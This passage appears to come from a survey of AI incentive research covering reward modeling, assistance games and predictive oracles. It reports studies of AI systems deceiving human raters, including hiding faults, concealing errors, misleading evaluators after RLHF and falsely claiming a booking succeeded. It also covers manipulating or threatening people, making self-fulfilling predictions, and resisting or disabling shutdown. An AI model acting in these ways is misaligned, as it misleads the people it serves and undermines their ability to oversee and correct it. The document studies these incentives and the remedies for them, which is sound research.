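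These results also require that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the agent's code, for example, the agent might rewrite its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score only states, regardless of which function is in force. For TI-considering agents, it must also carry no information about how the environment works. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

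### What learning algorithms do

Standard algorithms differ in how they treat interference with their later behavior. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four of them in two small grid environments. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random.

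| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Q-learning values an action as though the best available action will follow, even if something will prevent the agent from taking that next action. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it learns that interruptions and drunkenness reduce its reward. None of the four algorithms behaved well in both grids. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer could make Q-learning behave well in both by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment, while treating the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's actions. The experiments altered actions, not reward functions, so they support the distinction only by analogy.

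Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built current-reward-function optimization into standard deep reinforcement learning. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. They tested the method on four grids and three simulated robot tasks. One grid was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that made rocks appear to give a reward of +10. In all seven tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward they were given.

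The method needs initial training data in which nobody has exploited the flaw. Opryshko and colleagues varied the amount of this data in one grid, and with none the method did no better than the ordinary learner. Freezing the reward model learned from the initial data matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection comes from that data. The check mattered where the frozen model contained errors. None of the tasks included a designer who corrects the reward function partway through. The method is a TI-considering design because it predicts how new data will change the agent and evaluates the result using present estimates, so it would probably reject some legitimate corrections too.

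In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove an agent's resistance to correction while keeping its foresight. He lets the agent refuse updates from an official channel without penalty. He then scores every action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. In the ten-step example, working and accepting the correction scores $10+\delta$, while using a step to block it scores at most $9+\delta$, so the agent works and accepts. It still has a reason to avoid accidental damage to its goal, because the option to refuse covers only official updates.

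Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behavior in grid experiments. In a test with language models, a version that changed only the prompt sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid shutdown. The method relies on the agent losing something when it interferes with the official channel, such as by blocking an update. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to prefer leaving the channel alone.

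## Reward modeling and the incentive to influence human feedback

The reward functions in the previous section were hand-written programs. For many tasks nobody knows how to write such a program, even though people can recognize good work when they see it. Reward modeling instead trains a model on human feedback and uses that model to compute the agent's reward. The feedback can be comparisons between two pieces of behavior, demonstrations of the task, or numerical scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant, uses reward modeling. People judge the language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

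### The diagram

In their 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues add two kinds of node to the basic MDP diagram. The node $D_i$ is the feedback data from step $i$, and $\Theta^H$ stands for the human's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. Two equations describe how they work:

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i; \Theta^H), \qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}).$$

$G$ is the process that generates feedback, such as a person watching what the agent has done so far and scoring it. $M$ is the reward model, which scores the current state after training on all the feedback from earlier steps. The preferences therefore affect the reward only through the feedback.

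The diagram has no node for the reward model because the feedback data determine it, so arrows can go directly from the data to the rewards. The diagram does need a node for the rater's preferences, $\Theta^H$, because her past judgments help predict her future ones although neither causes the other, and $\Theta^H$ is their common cause.

### From action to feedback to reward

The agent's first action affects the feedback, and the feedback affects later rewards:

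$$A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_3.$$

Both paths lead from a decision through feedback to a utility node. Once the modeler has fixed the agent's later policy, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the feedback under the graphical criterion. Everitt and colleagues drew this conclusion in August 2019, in the first version of their paper on reward tampering. They distinguish tampering from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in its reward function without changing anything. Continual feedback is a promising remedy for gaming, because the user can penalize a bad strategy as soon as it appears. But an agent could stop the user from giving feedback and keep exploiting the mistake, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward.

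The agent can learn from feedback only if the feedback depends on its behavior, so the path from behavior to feedback is not a flaw in itself. The concern is feedback manipulation, in which the agent gains reward by changing what a human believes or reports instead of doing what the human wants.

Suppose an AI system inspects a pump and writes a report. A person scores the report, and the updated reward model later gives the system exactly that score as its reward. An honest report, which mentions a fault, is worth 6 to the person and receives a reward of 6. A report that hides the fault is worth 2 to the person but receives 8, because the pump appears sound. The optimal policy is therefore to hide the fault. If the system still hid the fault but the feedback were what the honest report would have received, the reward would fall from 8 to 6, so the system has an incentive to influence the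 feedback. Hiding the fault leaves the person 4 worse off than the honest report would, but this loss does not affect the system's reward.

Now suppose the person finds half of all hidden faults and gives those reports a score of 0. Hiding the fault then earns 4 on average, so honesty becomes optimal. The incentive on the feedback is the same size as before, because the honest system would lose 2 if its feedback came from the other report. The diagram is also the same. The system switches to honesty when the person finds more than a quarter of hidden faults.

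### What the human sees, what the human wants and what gets stored

An agent could get better feedback by hiding a fault from the rater, changing the rater's preferences so that she no longer cares about faults, or editing the stored scores. To distinguish these, a modeler would need extra nodes for what the rater sees ($O_i$) and the verdict she gives ($F_i$), with $D_i$ as the stored record. The modeler would also need a separate node for the rater's preferences at each step.

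| What the agent influences | Path in the more detailed diagram | Treatment in the published diagram |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | $A_1 \to O_1 \to F_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$ | Part of the arrow $A_1 \to D_1$ |
| The stored data | $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$ | Part of the same arrow |
| What the human wants | $A_1 \to \Theta^H_2 \to F_2 \to D_2 \to R_3$ | Impossible, because no arrow enters $\Theta^H$ |

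The published diagram separates preferences from the other two targets only under the assumption that the agent cannot change preferences. It also cannot distinguish deceiving a rater from breaking into a database, which require quite different defenses.

Some recent research casts doubt on the assumption that preferences are fixed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. If preferences depend this much on how someone asks, an agent that controls what the human sees may also influence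 what the human wants. But neither result shows an AI system changing anyone's preferences. A modeler could also keep $\Theta^H$ fixed and treat the inconsistency as noise in $G$, in how people report what they want.

Wu also found that, in models with between 86 million and 2 billion parameters, between a sixth and a third of the stored labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal halved. An agent would need to alter many records to have that effect. But the usual check on a reward model, how often it picks the better of two answers, barely changed, so developers relying on it could miss the damage.

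### Frozen reward models and recursive reward modeling

In the 2019 equations the reward model keeps learning while the agent acts. Developers can instead train it once, on data $D_0$ from before the agent's first action, and then freeze it. The reward becomes $R_i = M(S_i \mid D_0)$. No path leads from any action to $D_0$, so the criterion rules out an incentive to influence the feedback. (Another way to weaken the path is to give approval separately from the action taken.)

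Freezing the reward model does not stop the system from hiding faults. If the earlier raters gave 8 to reports that hid faults, the frozen model will keep giving them 8, and the inspection system will keep hiding faults. This is reward gaming instead of feedback manipulation. The system may still mislead whoever reads its reports, but only as a side effect, since its reward no longer depends on what they think. Freezing also means that a reader who discovers the fault can't lower the reward until the developers train a new model.

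Many developers will want a middle option, freezing the reward model during training but replacing it from time to time. Whether the path through feedback then returns depends on the time span the agent's objective covers. An agent scored on single answers has no incentive to shape the next reward model, but an agent scored on rewards from both before and after the replacement could have one.

In recursive reward modeling, an earlier AI system would assist the rater. If it helped her find more than a quarter of hidden faults, the inspection system would do better by being honest. Everitt and colleagues treat such assistants as part of $G$, so the diagram looks the same with or without them. They considered giving the assistants their own decision and utility nodes, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. Without those nodes, the diagram cannot show an assistant's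 own incentives. If the assistant's reward also came from the rater's approval, it might have a reason to leave some faults unmentioned.

### The theory of raters who see only part of what happened

The inspection example depends on the rater being unable to see the pump. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this situation. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant hid one or left the system untouched. Since users dislike visible errors, the assistant learns to hide them.

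Let $V$ be the true total reward of a course of events, and let $V_{\text{obs}}$ be the total the human expects after seeing only part of it. Lang and colleagues assume that the human prefers one course of events, $s$, to another, $s'$, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,[V_{\text{obs}}(s)-V_{\text{obs}}(s')]\right)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Standard RLHF assumes that people compare the true values. When what the human sees follows deterministically from what happened, unlimited comparison data therefore lead RLHF to learn $V_{\text{obs}}$, apart from a constant, in place of $V$. The agent then gets its reward for how things look, even if the reward model is frozen.

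The theory defines two ways this can go wrong. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if the human overestimates it more and it looks at least as good. Hiding the pump's fault fits this definition because the rater overestimates the report that hides it by 6 and the honest report by 0, and scores them 8 and 6. A policy shows overjustification if it makes the human underestimate the agent less but gives up true value to do so. The software assistant does this when it fills the screen with needlessly detailed logs to show that it is working. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal one.

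The result depends on the human not knowing the agent's policy. A perfect reasoner who knew that the agent always hid faults would discount reports that show no faults, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. Lang and colleagues also show that a learning algorithm with a good model of the human's beliefs can sometimes recover the true values from the same feedback. In other cases, the feedback fits several sets of values, and acting on the wrong one can be arbitrarily bad.

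### Experiments with language models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, each with a fixed reward. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on general preferences. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

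| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

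Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these numbers show in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the set-up with the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

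They did not rerun the other two set-ups or the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, their result weakens the case that ordinary RLHF produced the effect. It also fits the pump example, in which the system is honest once honesty earns more reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. When they rewarded three small language models only for outcomes in a search task, the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to nearly 100%.

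The timing of feedback also matters. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave the ratings during training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

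| Measure | Immediate ratings | Ratings after simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. In the diagram, an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can influence that expectation. The simulation replaces the expectation with an outcome that does not depend on how the assistant describes the product. This weakens the path from the assistant's words to its reward but may not remove it, because the rater still remembers the conversation.

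A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), suggests that the assistants trained on immediate ratings had not simply become confused about the products. It measured how often one assistant told customers that a product had a feature they wanted. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The study also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs were about as accurate after RLHF as before, but the assistant's claims matched them much less closely.

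All of these assistants learned from a fixed reward or a fixed set of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead collected new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users after each round of training. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way the user could not see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, simulated users asked for support with harmful habits. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

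Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be open to manipulation, so the experiment does not show how common such users are. It also does not show that the assistant planned to change its future reward, since each round only reinforced whatever had earned a thumbs-up. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

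Similar doubts apply to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational, and it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. A causal influence diagram covers only the reward, so an increase in sycophancy after RLHF does not by itself confirm the incentive in the diagram.

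## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a diagram with two decision-makers

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, treats the human as a second decision-maker, whereas in reward modeling the human is only a source of feedback. The human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot has to infer this from the human's actions.

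*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function by assuming that she pursues it efficiently. The paper identifies two problems with using that method alone. First, a robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted the goal it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are. In CIRL, the robot's goal is to maximize the human's reward, and the human can choose her actions partly to inform the robot.

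In one of the paper's examples, the human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot started with all preferences equally likely and expected her to act as if alone, it would conclude from the two paperclips that she probably likes paperclips much better and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate objective for either.

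### The diagram, compared with reward modeling

Everitt and colleagues start from the basic MDP diagram and add the human's action $A^H_i$ at each step and her fixed preferences $\Theta^H$. The new arrows are

$$\Theta^H \to A^H_i, \qquad \Theta^H \to R_i, \qquad A^H_i \to S_{i+1}, \qquad A^H_i \to A_{i+1}.$$

The last arrow is an information link, because the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own next action. The human's actions play much the same role as the feedback data $D_i$ in reward modeling, but the arrows connected to them differ.

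| Relationship | Reward modeling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences to reward | $\Theta^H \to D_1 \to R_2$ | $\Theta^H \to R_2$ |
| Preferences to the human's input | $\Theta^H \to D_1$ | $\Theta^H \to A^H_1$ |
| Human's input to the next state | No arrow | $A^H_1 \to S_2$ |
| Human's input to reward | $D_1 \to R_2$ | Only through the state or the robot's later actions |
| How the diagram represents the human | A process that generates data | A decision-maker with the same utility nodes as the robot |

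The robot has no information links from the rewards, so it may finish the task still unsure how well it did. The human needs no such links because she already knows her preferences. Since the human and the robot share every utility node, an algorithm that searches a causal model for agents can wrongly identify them as a single agent.

### What the robot can gain by influencing the human

No arrow enters $\Theta^H$, so the robot has no incentive to change the human's preferences. It also can't raise its reward just by distorting what it learns about them, because its beliefs affect the reward only through its later actions. With worse information, those actions serve the human's true preferences less well on average.

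In CIRL, the inspection system from the previous section would receive a reward equal to each report's actual value to the person. That reward would be 6 for an honest report and 2 for one that hid the fault, however pleased she was with it.

The robot can still affect later rewards through what the human does:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to A^H_2 \to S_3 \to R_3, \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to A^H_2 \to A_3 \to S_4 \to R_4.$$

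On the left, the human's action changes the world directly, while on the right it informs the robot, which then acts. If the modeler fixes the human's policy and the robot's later policy, the graphical criterion for one decision applies and allows an instrumental control incentive on the human's action.

Suppose a person wants to build either a shelf or a table, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The robot earns 1 for preparing the right parts and 0 for the wrong ones. If it acts at once, it earns 0.5 on average. If she picks up a board that suits her goal 90% of the time, and the robot watches her choice before acting, it earns 0.9 on average. The robot could also sort the boards, which raises her accuracy to 95%, or hide the table boards, which forces her to pick up a shelf board whichever she wants to build.

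| Robot's first step | Chance that her choice matches her goal | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | (robot does not wait) | 0.5 |
| Watch | 90% | 0.9 |
| Sort the boards, then watch | 95% | 0.95 |
| Hide the table boards, then watch | 50% | 0.5 |

The robot's best plan is to sort the boards. If it sorted them but she chose as she would have without the sorting, its reward would fall from 0.95 to 0.9, so it has an incentive to influence her choice. It has no reason to hide the table boards. A robot rewarded for matching the board she picked up, rather than her goal, would earn 1 in each of the last three rows, so its reward wouldn't depend on which board she chose.

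### When the influence is benign

If the reward is right and both players share it, anything the robot gains by influencing the human is also a gain for her, though the influence may still look objectionable. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shares the human's reward would ever hide information from her.

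The optimal assistant would often reveal more information, unlike the software assistant in the previous section, which learned to hide error messages. In a similar example by Emmons and colleagues, an installation succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on.

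But they also found three reasons for an optimal assistant to hide things:

- It may know something it cannot tell the user. If it knows which versions of a program will work on her machine, it can remove the others from the list she sees.
- It may need to learn her preferences. If she is choosing between two similar computers, it can make one look like a different type to find out which type she prefers.
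- She may make mistakes. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact value, while a summary says only which option is better. If people choose more reliably when the gap between options is larger, the summary can help. Under a standard model of noisy choice, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

If the human and the assistant can communicate freely, the assistant no longer needs to filter the list or disguise the computer, though it may still prefer the summary. Emmons and colleagues call this behavior interference rather than deception, because a human who knew the assistant's policy could still form accurate beliefs. However, few users know their assistant's policy that well. A user might also object to the disguised computer on principle, and the assistant would account for that objection only if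 the reward reflected it.

The benefit also depends on rewarding the robot for what the human achieves as well as for what it does itself. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In one variant, they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warned that such an assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

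### When the robot's model is wrong

So far the robot has had a correct prior over the human's preferences and a correct model of how she acts on them. Suppose instead that it starts out 95% sure she wants a shelf. If she picks up a table board, its confidence falls only to about 68%, so it prepares the shelf anyway. If its initial confidence exceeds 90%, her choice of board never changes what it does, and a person who wants a table gets shelf parts every time. The diagram does not change, because the arrows show what the robot observes but not whether it interprets the observation correctly.

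Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, applied this objection to shutdown. Earlier that year, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that a robot unsure of the human's preferences can have a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that continuing would be harmful. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to mistake the −50 for +54. A robot with this error always chooses the risky action and ignores any order to shut down, because it expects to gain by continuing. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2 each, so the human loses on average whatever orders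 she gives.

More evidence about the human's preferences does not help, because even a robot that knew them perfectly would calculate the wrong reward from them. The earlier theorems assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given what it has seen. Carey argues that if the designers could guarantee correct beliefs in this sense, they would have little need for a shutdown button.

Carey considers several remedies:

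- **Hard-code obedience to the shutdown command.** The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situations where the command works will do so.
- **Reward the robot for shutting down.** A large reward makes even a correct robot shut down. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for stopping fails if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the button.
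- **Test the model first.** The robot obeys for a while and takes over only if its model predicts the human's orders. This fails if the robot confuses two actions, because it can predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong one.

He favors a small, verified module that can override the robot and that the robot has no incentive to disable, even if the rest of its design is wrong. He thinks such a system could fit within CIRL, but it would rely on the override and not just on the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants.

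A mistaken model of human behavior can cause similar problems. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning what they liked. A robot with the right model of their learning helped them, but one that assumed they already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than if they had no robot.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can ignore the human even when its prior is not extreme. In their example, a human and a robot each have one block left to add to a stack. One shape, call it the wide shape, needs both blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, so it expects someone building the tall shape to place her block in either position equally often. If the robot initially gives the wide shape probability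 $b$, a block at the side raises this to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. With $b=0.25$, for example, the probability rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. The human cannot get the wide shape, whatever she does.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the human chooses her action to inform it. It takes a block placed at the side to mean she wants the wide shape, and a block placed on top to mean she wants the tall one. If the human signals this way, the robot completes the right shape every time. They prove that this solution is optimal in games where the human can signal every goal clearly without making herself worse off.

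Other researchers had worried that such a robot would do badly with people who were not trying to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. But in their own example, with $b=0.25$ and a human who acts as if alone, the new robot builds the right shape less often than the original, 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. The new robot always gets the wide shape right but gets the tall shape right only half the time.

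### Better human models and learning algorithms

One response to these problems is to learn the human model from data. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a faster way to solve the game that no longer required a perfectly rational human. Laidlaw and colleagues then studied a house-building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. They compared eight human models, some of them trained on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Models that only maximized reward predicted human actions poorly and built much faster than people. Models that combined imitation of the recordings with planning produced the best assistants.

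With the chosen human model, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that assistance games can work in a fairly complex setting, although the goal was always a house and the training reward was exact.

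Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way. A simulated user would have a hidden task, and a second model, given that task, would judge the finished conversation. The assistant would then gain no reward by fooling the user. But the hidden task would affect the reward only through the second model's judgment, so an assistant able to fool that model would have an incentive to do so, like the one in reward modeling.

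*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Unlike the robot in the 2019 diagram, this assistant sees the reward after each round.

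The human's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can match the best fixed policies against an adversary who chooses each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds. With three possible preferences and two available signals, the adversary can limit the players to half the maximum reward, while the best fixed policies would have earned at least two thirds. The guarantee therefore depends on there being no arrow from past actions to preferences, as does the argument that a CIRL robot has no incentive to change what people want.

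A more basic objection is that people may not have a single reward function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values are incommensurable, $\Theta^H$ does not represent anything real. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the problem by training the robot to increase the human's influence over what happens next, whatever she wants. The robot's objective then does not need $\Theta^H$, but the robot has an incentive to give her more influence even when she would prefer that it do the job for her.

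### Several people with separate assistants

When each person has her own assistant, an assistant can affect people whose rewards it does not share. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an example in which two human-assistant teams make two types of vaccine. Each human cares about how many of each type exist, but the two may value the types differently. The humans state which type they prefer, and each assistant then makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each.

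The first team's assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the second team's human conceals her preference. Her best response is to give in. Let $A^1$ and $A^2$ be the assistants' actions, $A^{H2}$ the second human's statement and $R^1$ the first team's reward. The incentive follows the path

$$A^1 \to A^{H2} \to A^2 \to S \to R^1.$$

The first assistant gains by changing what the second one learns about its own human. In a forum post with the same title, Ward (2022) classes such an incentive as manipulation if the influence leaves the target worse off and as cooperation if it leaves her better off. Ward also shows that if a manipulator can make people behave however it likes, regardless of their preferences, their behavior reveals nothing about what they want. Even the suspicion of manipulation can have this effect, because an observer who cannot rule it out does not know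 how to interpret their behavior.

Ward and colleagues propose that assistants assume all humans have similar preferences, so that each assistant can learn about its own human by watching the others. In the vaccine example, the assumption works if the weights that the two humans give to type 1 differ by less than 1/18. Suppose the first human prefers type 1 and the second prefers type 2. The first human's weight on type 1 must then be between 1/2 and 5/9, so 90 vaccines of type 1 are worth less than 50 to her, while 50 of each are worth exactly 50. The first assistant can therefore learn from the second human's honest answer that it should make both types, which it could not have learned from its own human's answer, and making the threat is no longer worthwhile.

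But the assumption may be false, and an assistant might interrogate people for information instead of threatening them. Influencing people may also be worth more to the assistant than learning from them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented on the post that the remedy was temporary at best. Once an assistant has learned all it can about its own human, it gains nothing more by watching the others and can go back to manipulating them.

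Ward agreed and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption. Ward suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for example by modeling human preferences as changing over time, but had not found a more robust way to stop assistants with different goals from manipulating one another.

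## Predictors and oracles whose answers can change the outcome

The question-answering systems in the 2019 comparison affect the world mainly through the people who read their answers, but a prediction that many people trust can still change the event it predicts.

### From supervised learning to self-fulfilling prophecies

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that already have correct answers, such as images with labels. Everitt and colleagues draw this with a question $Q$, an answer $A$, a state $S$ that determines which answer is correct, and a reward $R$. The main arrows are

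$$Q \to A, \qquad A \to R, \qquad S \to R.$$

No arrow runs from the answer to the state, because someone labeled the image without seeing the system's answer. The graphical criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state, and the system can raise its reward only by answering correctly. The same diagram fits theorem proving, where a program checks each proposed proof, and act-based agents, which choose each action based on how a person would rate that action on its own.

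The assumption fails when the label comes from events that follow the answer. A company that keeps training a stock-price predictor on live data, for example, gets each label after traders have seen the prediction. The diagram then needs an arrow from $A$ to $S$, which creates the path

$$A \to S \to R.$$

The system may now gain by influencing the state. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a stock will soon be worthless could bankrupt the company, and the system would get full reward for accuracy. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when traders act on a price forecast and make it wrong.

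Suppose an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, has to predict whether a bank will fail. Its reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. If it predicts survival, the bank fails with probability 0.10. The expected reward is therefore 0.95 for predicting failure and 0.90 for predicting survival. The oracle predicts failure, which raises its expected reward by only 0.05 but makes the bank more than nine times as likely to fail. If it predicted failure but the bank fared as it would have after a prediction of survival, its expected reward would be only 0.10. The oracle therefore has an incentive to influence the bank's fate.

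It is less clear that ordinary training would produce an oracle like this. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on independent labels to keep acting as if its answers did not affect the outcome, even after people start to use it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is less confident and lists four ways the incentive could arise even if nobody trains for it:

- The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score.
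- Something other than the training algorithm, such as market competition, may favor models whose predictions come true.
- A model trained on historical data may generalize badly once it knows that it can influence outcomes.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. They worried that a very capable oracle might persuade people to release it from confinement, and assumed that at least one of its possible answers would succeed. In their design, a random process occasionally withholds the answer from everyone. An automated scorer then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone sees the answer.

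Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $W$ the event that the system withholds it. The scorer uses a proper scoring rule $s(F,o)$, which gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's expected reward is

$$P(W)\,\mathbb{E}[\,s(F,o)\mid W\,].$$

When $W$ happens, nobody reads $o$, so $F$ does not depend on $o$. The best answer is therefore $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid W]$, the value of $F$ the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer.

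Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.20 when nobody reads the prediction. In those cases, the expected reward is 0.20 for predicting failure and 0.80 for predicting survival, so the counterfactual oracle predicts survival. If the system withholds one answer in a hundred, the expected rewards averaged over all questions are 0.002 and 0.008, so survival is still the better answer. When depositors read the prediction, the bank fails with a probability of only 0.10.

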